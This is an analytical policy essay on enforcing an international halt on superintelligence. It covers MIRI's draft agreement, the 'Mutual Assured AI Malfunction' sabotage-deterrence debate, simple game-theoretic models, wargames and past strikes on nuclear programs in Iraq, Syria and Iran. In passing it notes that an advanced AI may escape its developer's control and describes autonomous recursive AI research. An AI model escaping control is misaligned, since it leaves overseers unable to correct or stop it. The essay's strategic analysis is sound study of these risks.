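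The comparison is a reply to doubts that the United States and China could ever cooperate. When frightened enough, both countries have worked with governments they detested. The comparison also explains why members might accept large costs. The United States spent more than 40% of its GDP on the Second World War at the peak, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

*The Coalition* differs from the draft on deterrence. In their notes on Article XII, Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". MIRI argues in the essay that deterrence cannot solve the problem, because some powerful people want superintelligence too much for any threat to stop them. Members would therefore have to make it impossible to build. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since taking away someone's chips also discourages them from trying. But if some governments cannot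 be deterred, members should expect to carry out Article XII rather than hope that the threat of it will be enough.

MIRI admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the threat may not be clear, external or possible to defeat. Whether the threat is external matters most here, because the two countries most likely to build superintelligence would lead the proposed alliance, whereas Persia and Nazi Germany were outside the alliances that fought them. The halt might also have to last for decades. By MIRI's dates, the longest-lived coalition on its list is the Chinese one, which lasted ten years before the civil war resumed.

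The draft also does not require any member to join an attack, or to help another member that suffers retaliation for one, though military alliances usually include such commitments. If a nuclear-armed country defied the halt, every government might reasonably prefer that another country carry out the strike.

MIRI imagines that one great power is fairly sure superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hold back. A commenter on the essay thought they could cooperate even if they were less worried than that, because each would fear advanced AI in an enemy's hands whether or not it was hard to control. He hoped they would keep it from everyone else, much as Washington and Moscow once limited the spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote that fighting each other over it would be "very risky". His arrangement would be safer than the draft's, but it would let the two leading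 developers continue their work on advanced AI, which MIRI wrote the agreement to prevent.

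## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by sabotage without a treaty

In March 2025, eight months before MIRI published its draft agreement, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that states would hold each other back without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper predicted that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for superintelligence, and that countries expecting this would hesitate to make one. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

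"Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM as both a forecast and a recommendation, which confused some readers. It predicts that states will threaten each other's AI projects whatever anyone advises, and recommends that they do so in an orderly way.

### Why rivals would attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence without trying to stop it, because the rival would either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and have power over everyone else.

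They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow into a gap that nobody can close. Six months later, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They added that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. They also think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

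*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the ways rivals could interfere as an escalation ladder. States would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, then physical strikes on the data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps give the other side a chance to back down.

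Three measures are meant to keep sabotage from turning into a general war. States should tell each other in advance what would provoke them and how they would respond. They should build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They should also let rivals see enough of their AI work, at first through spying and later through inspections, to tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs a consumer chatbot.

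Mutual Assured AI Malfunction requires governments to leave some of their most valuable facilities open to attack, and spending on such facilities would probably be hard to justify. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be good enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, yet leave the project visible and vulnerable to a rival government.

### How the comparison with nuclear weapons holds up

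In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, checked MAIM against seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence work. They found that MAIM clearly lacked four of them and might lack the other three.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A missile launch is unmistakable | AI improves gradually, with no obvious moment to act |
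| Visibility | The target can see missiles coming | Satellites see buildings, but not how capable the AI inside is |
| Attribution | The target knows who fired | AI-enabled attacks may be hard to trace |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows what would survive an attack by advanced AI |
| Success | Retaliation is almost sure to devastate the attacker | The developer may restore the model or rebuild the site |
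| Control | Warheads do not launch themselves | An advanced AI may escape its developer's control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments regard a training run as a provocation |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM shouldn't be judged by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM works by sabotaging an AI project before it succeeds. The saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or know who carried one out. The developer doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project either, since the loss is the same. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and they expect MAIM to last only until states can set up something more reliable.

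The reply addresses attribution and surviving a first strike, but it makes it more important that rival projects are visible and that sabotage works. Under MAD, a government can wait until the missiles are in the air, but under MAIM it has to find the right project, judge how close it is to success, and stop it before anything has happened.

### When a threat deters

A threat deters if both sides know what is forbidden, violations are visible, the target believes the threat, and the target can safely hold back. People often forget the last condition, but a government that expects to lose everything by holding back has no reason to do so.

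A small model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that a state gains B = 10 if its bid for superintelligence succeeds and loses C = 5 if a rival stops it, while staying out of the race is worth zero. If d is the chance that the rival stops it in time, racing is worth:

(1 − d) × 10 − d × 5 = 10 − 15d

The state races whenever d is below two-thirds. For other values of B and C, the threshold is B ÷ (B + C).

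To stop the project, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to attack, and carry out an attack that works. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives d. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be above 87% to deter the state. The table shows what happens when one of them falls.

| Situation | Rival notices in time | Rival then attacks | Attack works | d | Value of racing |
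|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, vulnerable project | 95% | 90% | 90% | 77% | −1.5 |
| State hides the project | 60% | 90% | 90% | 49% | +2.7 |
| State hardens the site | 95% | 90% | 50% | 43% | +3.6 |
| State disperses the project over five sites | 95% | 90% | 59% | 50% | +2.4 |
| Rival fears retaliation | 95% | 50% | 90% | 43% | +3.6 |

The figure for dispersal assumes that an attack on each site has a 90% chance of working and that any surviving site could complete the project. Any one of these changes would make racing worthwhile. The percentages are made up, but they show why the MAIM proposal calls for states to leave their projects exposed.

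C deserves as much attention as d. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organization, argued in an early critique that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, since both lose the program. In the model, C is only how much worse off a state is if it tries and fails than if it never tries, so on this view C is small. If C is 0.5, the state races unless d is above 95%. Their argument probably goes too far, since a state that keeps going until it is attacked also loses what it spent by continuing, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars.

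Staying out of the race may also be unsafe. If the rival then has a 30% chance of winning, an outcome worth −10 to the state that stayed out, staying out is worth −3, and the state races unless d is above 87%.

False alarms add to the danger. Suppose that one in twenty large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that spies recognize 90% of the real bids but mistake 10% of ordinary projects for bids. About two-thirds of their alarms will be false. A rival that attacks on weak evidence catches more real bids but also harms states that held back. If a state that stays out has a 30% chance of losing 5 in a mistaken attack, the threshold rises from 67% to 77%, about the value of d for the open project.

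It can be rational to attack an AI project before knowing whether it is a threat, if waiting would make the attack less likely to work. Suppose American intelligence sees a 50% chance that a Chinese project is a bid for dominance, which would mean a loss of 10 for the United States if it succeeded. An attack would mean a loss of 3 from retaliation and the risk of war, and today it has an 80% chance of working. Attacking now gives an expected loss of 4. If the chance of success would still be 80% in a year, waiting until then to find out, and attacking only if the bid is real, gives an expected loss of 2.5. But if China is moving the chips into a mountain, and the chance of success will fall to 40%, waiting gives an expected loss of 4.5. The United States then does better to attack now, although the project may be harmless.

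### Can rivals see enough?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to think they cannot. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply to Arnold.

Arnold's first reason is that governments would be watching the wrong things. They can count chips and data centers, but advances in algorithms, model design and the use of training data may matter as much. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Counting chips can also cause false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

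His second reason is that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before anyone abroad understood what had happened. Each side might therefore expect the other to attack if it thinks a breakthrough is near, and so decide to attack first.

Third, there are many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone, some with several sites. China can spy on these laboratories more easily than American agencies can spy on Chinese ones, though Chinese companies help the Americans by releasing many of their models openly.

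Finally, spying creates its own problems. An agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its research too, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. States would also spread false information to make their programs look less advanced than they are.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does not defend MAIM, which only works if states can see what their rivals are doing. Their answer on speed is better. Arnold has in mind a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days, while they say that in most projections recursive self-improvement takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interfere.

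### Where is the line?

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. David Abecassis, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement, objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A foreign government would have to judge a model's capabilities from outside, when even its developers cannot predict them and often increase them after training.

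Abecassis also argues that the plan for transparency is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states can use the threat of attack to demand inspections. But the threat has to apply to something they can already detect, and they want inspections because they cannot detect it. To avoid this problem, they would have to threaten ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work even if its threshold is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. They add that if talking fails, a mild act of sabotage can show the other side that it has gone too far.

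The power grid example is of limited help because taking down a country's grid is plainly hostile, so governments can avoid crossing that line without knowing exactly where it is. AI companies train better models every month, so the line for AI training would have to be clearer. A mild cyberattack would also be a poor signal, since governments hack each other constantly and the victim might not recognize it as a warning.

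### Would anyone believe the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney think that the saboteur could be deterred. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack, and a missile fired at an American data center would be far more provocative. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. They might also doubt that they faced domination. When Wildeford and Delaney wrote, China was about six months behind the United States in AI, it could probably steal American models, and its nuclear weapons might remain a deterrent even against a country with superintelligence.

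An attack might not achieve much either. Abecassis notes that developers can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts a training run. The Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Chips of different kinds, spread among many operators, would be harder to wreck, and the operators could switch them off once they noticed an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that anyone could credibly threaten hundreds of separate targets.

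Abecassis concludes that sabotage would only delay a rival, and that delay is too mild a penalty to deter it when the prize is world dominance. States would have to threaten something the rival values more than its AI project. In the model, raising C from 5 to 40 lowers the threshold to 20%, so even an unreliable threat would be enough, but states would have to threaten a much larger war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend time and money protecting its data centers, which would slow its research. If it rejected inspections and hardened its sites after repeated warnings, others would have ample proof of its intentions and could consider stronger measures.

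This seems partly right, since protecting a large data center from missiles would be slow and expensive, and so much hot machinery is hard to put underground. But hardening reveals little about a government's intentions, because it would also want to protect its models from thieves. A worse problem, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

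The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defense with aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. They expect opinion to shift as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may shift, but a state that bombs its rival's data centers while expanding its own will struggle to convince others that it is defending the balance of power.

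*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. His list of possible attacks is longer and more extreme than most, and includes killing leading AI researchers and setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics.

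A one in four chance is a poor basis for a security policy, but it is high enough that both governments should plan for it.

### Formal models

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root of RAND modeled the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games in which each country can sabotage the other. In the first, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by acting selfishly, so they end up sabotaging each other even though their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root then added powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and found that each made the rivalry less stable. Cooperation became possible when he included shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

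His result partly supports MAIM. It suggests that rivals would sabotage each other, as Hendrycks and his coauthors predict. But deterrence works only if sabotage remains mostly a threat, and in Root's basic game both countries carry it out.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race without sabotage. Two countries simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up by neglecting safety, and exactly one of them gets there first. If both think the advantage of being first outweighs the danger, they tend to speed up. If they think the danger is greater, they may still speed up, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Convincing leaders of the danger could therefore produce some of the restraint that MAIM is meant to produce through threats.

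Fear of catastrophe may not be enough to delay deployment, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which players choose when to deploy AGI, and the longer they wait, the more they risk losing to someone else. It identifies a "suicide region" where players deploy early even though their expected payoff, including the risk of catastrophe, is negative. They do this because the winner takes everything, so waiting has lost its value. A binding promise to share enough of the winnings would remove the region.

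### Wargames

RAND ran an exercise called Two Moonshots six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how the players advised the US president in a crisis, guided by someone acting as national security adviser. In the scenario, they first heard that China's Communist Party had approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

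Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. All the players had to judge technical claims they could not quickly check. The exercise shows how beliefs about AGI might shape American advice, but it could not test whether a threat would deter China, because the players advised only one side.

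Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which teams play governments and companies. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically powerful AI, which the game's developers say is a growing concern. Chip supply disruptions slowed AI in these games but did not stop it, and they made the situation less stable.

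Abecassis saw much the same in two other tabletop exercises. The American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI at a reduced pace. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even air strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledged that he had seen only a limited number of games.

Players in a game face no real bombs, so they probably attack more readily than governments would. Still, none of these exercises gives much reason to hope that the threat alone would keep states from racing.

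### Giving rivals less reason to attack

Several researchers would rather address the fear that motivates the attacks. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a country can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, cannot find out about the project, or believe they can still win the race. They think a project this large would be nearly impossible to keep secret, and conclude that the United States should cooperate to avoid a race.

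*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage over them if it gained one. Rivals might need only be confident enough to prefer waiting to going to war. Delaney doubts that such promises would be worth much, because nobody could make so powerful a country keep them.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes another approach, resilience, in which countries make their AI industries better able to withstand disruption without slowing their own progress. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay fragile. It makes an attack less worthwhile, but if countries build it slowly, a rival who thinks an attack is necessary has a reason to strike before it is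 in place.

### What changes if both powers have agreed to a halt

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected a voluntary moratorium. They argued that armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and that without verification and a threat of force, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. MIRI's draft agreement provides for verification through inspectors and for the threat of force through Article XII, so the two camps are closer on this point than their proposals suggest.

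A halt would mostly remove the objection about unclear red lines, because any cluster above a set size would be a violation and nobody would have to decide whether a foreign laboratory is close to a recursion. Abecassis recommends such a line, set by limits on advanced chip factories or on large concentrations of computing power. The earlier line would also give governments more time to respond. Arnold's point about algorithms still applies in a different form, because better algorithms would let a cheat do more with the few chips that inspectors miss.

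False alarms should become rarer too, as long as a suspected country can clear itself by admitting inspectors. Waiting for better evidence then becomes less risky, which weakens the case for striking early. If inspections broke down, that case would grow stronger again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows a race during development but makes its final stage, the breakout, less stable.

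A halt also makes restraint safer, because a country that stops can see its rival stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, 2026) uses a formal model to show that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium under some conditions. But a halt raises the reward for cheating, because a country that broke out would have no competitors. If that doubled B to 20, deterring it would require a d of 80% instead of 67%.

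Critics object that sabotage is coercive. That objection is weaker against a halt when the target joined the agreement and accepted its penalties, and the attacker has given up the same technology, but it is just as strong when the target never joined.

An agreement helps least with the problem of credibility. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone would dare to attack a nuclear power's data centers, and their doubt applies to Article XII as much as to MAIM.

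Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to an agreement, because states that can already damage each other's projects would have reason to accept inspections. Delaney adds that a country worried enough to attack would probably also limit its own AI in return for a slowdown by its rival. But years of mutual threats could just as easily lead both countries to bury their chips and scatter them over many small sites. Inspectors would then have to find those sites before a halt could begin.

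## Air strikes on nuclear programs: Iraq, Syria and Iran

Nobody has bombed a data center to enforce a halt on AI, so both sides argue from attacks on nuclear programs. Yudkowsky cited the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and MIRI cites the 2025 strikes on Iran. The attackers hit most of their targets in both cases, and in Syria in 2007. What Iraq, Syria and Iran did afterward is more useful evidence of whether force can uphold a ban on a technology.

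### Iraq, 1981

Osirak was a 70-megawatt research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel first tried to talk France out of the sale. In April 1979 its agents blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment in a French port, but France and Iraq continued the project. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

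Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed he was preventing a second Holocaust, but experts disagreed widely about how dangerous the Osiraq reactor was. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made in a year: 1 kilogram according to the CIA, 2 according to the Iraqis, 4 according to the French and 8 according to the Israelis. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed five years to make enough for one by the CIA's estimate, or less than eight months by the Israelis'.

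Iraq would also have had to take the plutonium without anyone noticing, which Reiter thinks was close to impossible. French technicians worked at the site every day, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it suspected anything.

Historians learned much more after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they could interview Iraqi scientists and read captured records. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used several new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack set off a secret nuclear weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Before the raid, Saddam Hussein had told aides for years that he wanted nuclear weapons, but he had given his scientists little direction and had imprisoned two of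 the most senior.

One of the two was the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar. Three months after the raid, Saddam brought him back to work and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are probably rough, since former Iraqi scientists' accounts of the program contradict one another, and a former weapons inspector came to believe that one of the scientists had exaggerated his experiences. Even if the later figures are several times too high, the program grew greatly.

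Iraq also hid its nuclear program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their factories, hide sources of heat from reconnaissance, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repairs.

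The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes a classified assessment in which the US State Department's intelligence branch warned that the raid might have done more harm than good and predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and plans for a thousand more. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

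After Saddam invaded Kuwait, the American-led coalition that drove him out in 1991 bombed the nuclear sites it knew about but missed much of the rest. Inspectors had to find and dismantle what remained, as Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*.

Defenders of the Osirak raid point out that Iraq never got a bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that later events held back both Iraq and Syria for much longer than the physical damage alone would have. France refused to rebuild Osirak, and uranium enrichment proved so hard that Iraq had not mastered it ten years later.

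Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. He argues that the raid led Iraq to replace a weak, inspected program with a stronger, uninspected one. The main question is whether Saddam would have started a secret program without the raid. His remarks to aides suggest that he might have, though probably later and with less money. Only his blunder in Kuwait stopped the program he did start, and Israel could not have planned on that.

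### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor, with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush refused because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or public justification, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. But few leaders condemned the Israeli attack, and Syria did not retaliate.

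Israeli leaders had considered retaliation a real threat, according to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), which drew on interviews with some two dozen Israeli and American officials. Israel tried to prevent it by saying nothing about the strike. Psychologists who had profiled Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, advised the Israeli military that he might hold back if Israel did not corner him by claiming credit. Officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial", according to The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria*. Assad had his own reason to stay quiet, since a public complaint would have raised the question of what Israel had bombed, and he had the site bulldozed instead.

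Of the three cases, Syria is the clearest success for the attackers. It never rebuilt the reactor. Ramberg attributes this to Syria's lack of the scientific capacity that Iraq had and Iran has in abundance.

Even so, Syria kept part of its nuclear program hidden for almost 19 years after the bombing. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at the bulldozed site in June 2008. In August 2026, after Assad had lost power, inspectors returned to Deir ez-Zor and visited a second site. The agency then confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for nuclear weapons, Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reported. Inspectors also found about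 73 tons of undeclared uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The bombing had not revealed this uranium, though it was of little use without a reactor.

A coalition enforcing a halt would find it hard to repeat Israel's silence. Yudkowsky wants the threat to be public, and Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement requires the attacker to publish a statement naming what it is attacking. Openness may make the threat clearer beforehand, but it also prevents the target from pretending nothing happened. Many large data centers have customers and appear in commercial satellite images, so a government could hardly deny losing one of them.

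### Iran, 2010 to 2026

Around 2010, long before anyone bombed Iran's nuclear program, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Ramberg judged that such cyberattacks had delayed the program by only months.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps warned that bombing would probably accomplish less in Iran than it had in Iraq and Syria, which had each relied on a single site. Iran had spread its program over many sites, might have secret ones as well, and had the engineers to rebuild without foreign help.

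Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 with heavy bombs designed to reach underground plants. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

Officials disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's program. President Trump said the sites were obliterated. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, put the delay at a few months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild its main facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because rebuilding an industry takes much longer than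 restarting a few surviving centrifuges. The time needed to restart enrichment may matter more for a country that already has highly enriched uranium.

Iran retaliated during the campaign by firing hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired on an American air base in Qatar, after giving enough warning that nobody died. A ceasefire took hold the next day.

The inspections have not recovered. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its condition or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers bombed.

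Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy reports that in the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr. Iran has also not said what became of its highly enriched uranium. Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

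At that meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. Grossi had told the UN Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that his agency has since suggested "incremental steps".

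Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran's position is self-serving, but it has a practical logic, because the attackers could also use an inspector's report on what survived to choose their next targets.

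On February 28, 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and nuclear sites were among the targets. The 2025 strikes had left the uranium unaccounted for and inspectors without access, so Iran's enemies could not be confident that the program was finished, and Iran had no trusted way to show it. The nuclear program was not the only reason for the war, and the 2025 strikes did not make the war inevitable.

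Some analysts had foreseen this problem. Ramberg wrote that the attackers should prepare to strike again, "perhaps multiple times", unless Iran openly gave up its suspect work or inspectors could finish the job. Before the strikes, Eisenstadt wrote for the Washington Institute that he expected Iran to rebuild in small hidden plants or deeply buried ones, and that further attacks might be necessary for years.

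### The cases side by side

| Attack | Delay | Concealment afterward | Retaliation | Nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed, from almost none to 15 years | Secret enrichment program until 1991 | None at the time | No |
| Syria, 2007 | Syria never rebuilt the reactor | Site bulldozed, uranium hidden until 2026 | None | No |
| Iran, Stuxnet | Months | Inspections continued | No military response | No |
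| Iran, June 2025 | Estimates from months to years | Inspectors shut out, uranium missing | Missiles at Israel and a US base | No |

Iraq was already at war with Iran in 1981 and could not easily have taken on Israel as well. Syria wanted to avoid a war. Iran had the means to hit back and did, and in the 2026 war its targets included commercial data centers in the Gulf. Retaliation varied with the target's strength and circumstances. None of the targets in the table had nuclear weapons, so these cases don't show how a nuclear-armed government would respond.

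### The larger record

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes from 1941 to 2012, those on Iraq and Syria, so the peacetime finding mostly summarizes these two disputed cases.

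They also noticed that strikes worked best long before the target was close to a bomb, when they had the least legitimacy under international law. Advocates of a halt would face the same trade-off, because they want governments to act before anyone can show that a data center is dangerous.

The stage of a program may also affect whether a country rebuilds after an attack. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country with little nuclear technology may give up because rebuilding would cost too much. A country that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more reason to, and an attack may persuade its leaders that they need a bomb. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and three or four cases are too few to establish it. Syria fits the first half well. Iran may come to fit the second, but nobody outside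 the country can currently tell.

Applied to the expected-loss test from earlier in the debate, these findings suggest that a single strike on a technically capable country is unlikely to prevent the outcome it targets. Strikes seem more useful as a way to gain time for something else, such as a change of government or a negotiated return of inspectors.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found little evidence that fear of retaliation or condemnation deterred attacks. States attacked when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive, and were then willing to accept serious consequences.

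That supports the idea that a threat of force can be believed, but the threat came from enemies. Fuhrmann notes that Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war, and he finds it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed Britain's. A halt would need its members to treat any country's large data center as a mortal danger, including a friendly country's, and states have not treated nuclear weapons that way.

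### The programs that nobody stopped by force

The nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty were not attacked while they were building their weapons, though some came close. Fuhrmann lists Egyptian plans to attack Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967 and Indian plans to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, long after Israel had acquired nuclear weapons, but they landed far from the reactor.

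The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994. William Perry, the defense secretary in 1994, later said the government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea. The United States made a deal instead, which eventually collapsed. North Korea had not yet tested a bomb, but it could have invaded South Korea. Reiter quotes an American general, Gary Luck, as saying that after an Osirak-style raid "they will be coming south." A government without nuclear weapons can therefore deter a strike if it can do enough damage in other ways.

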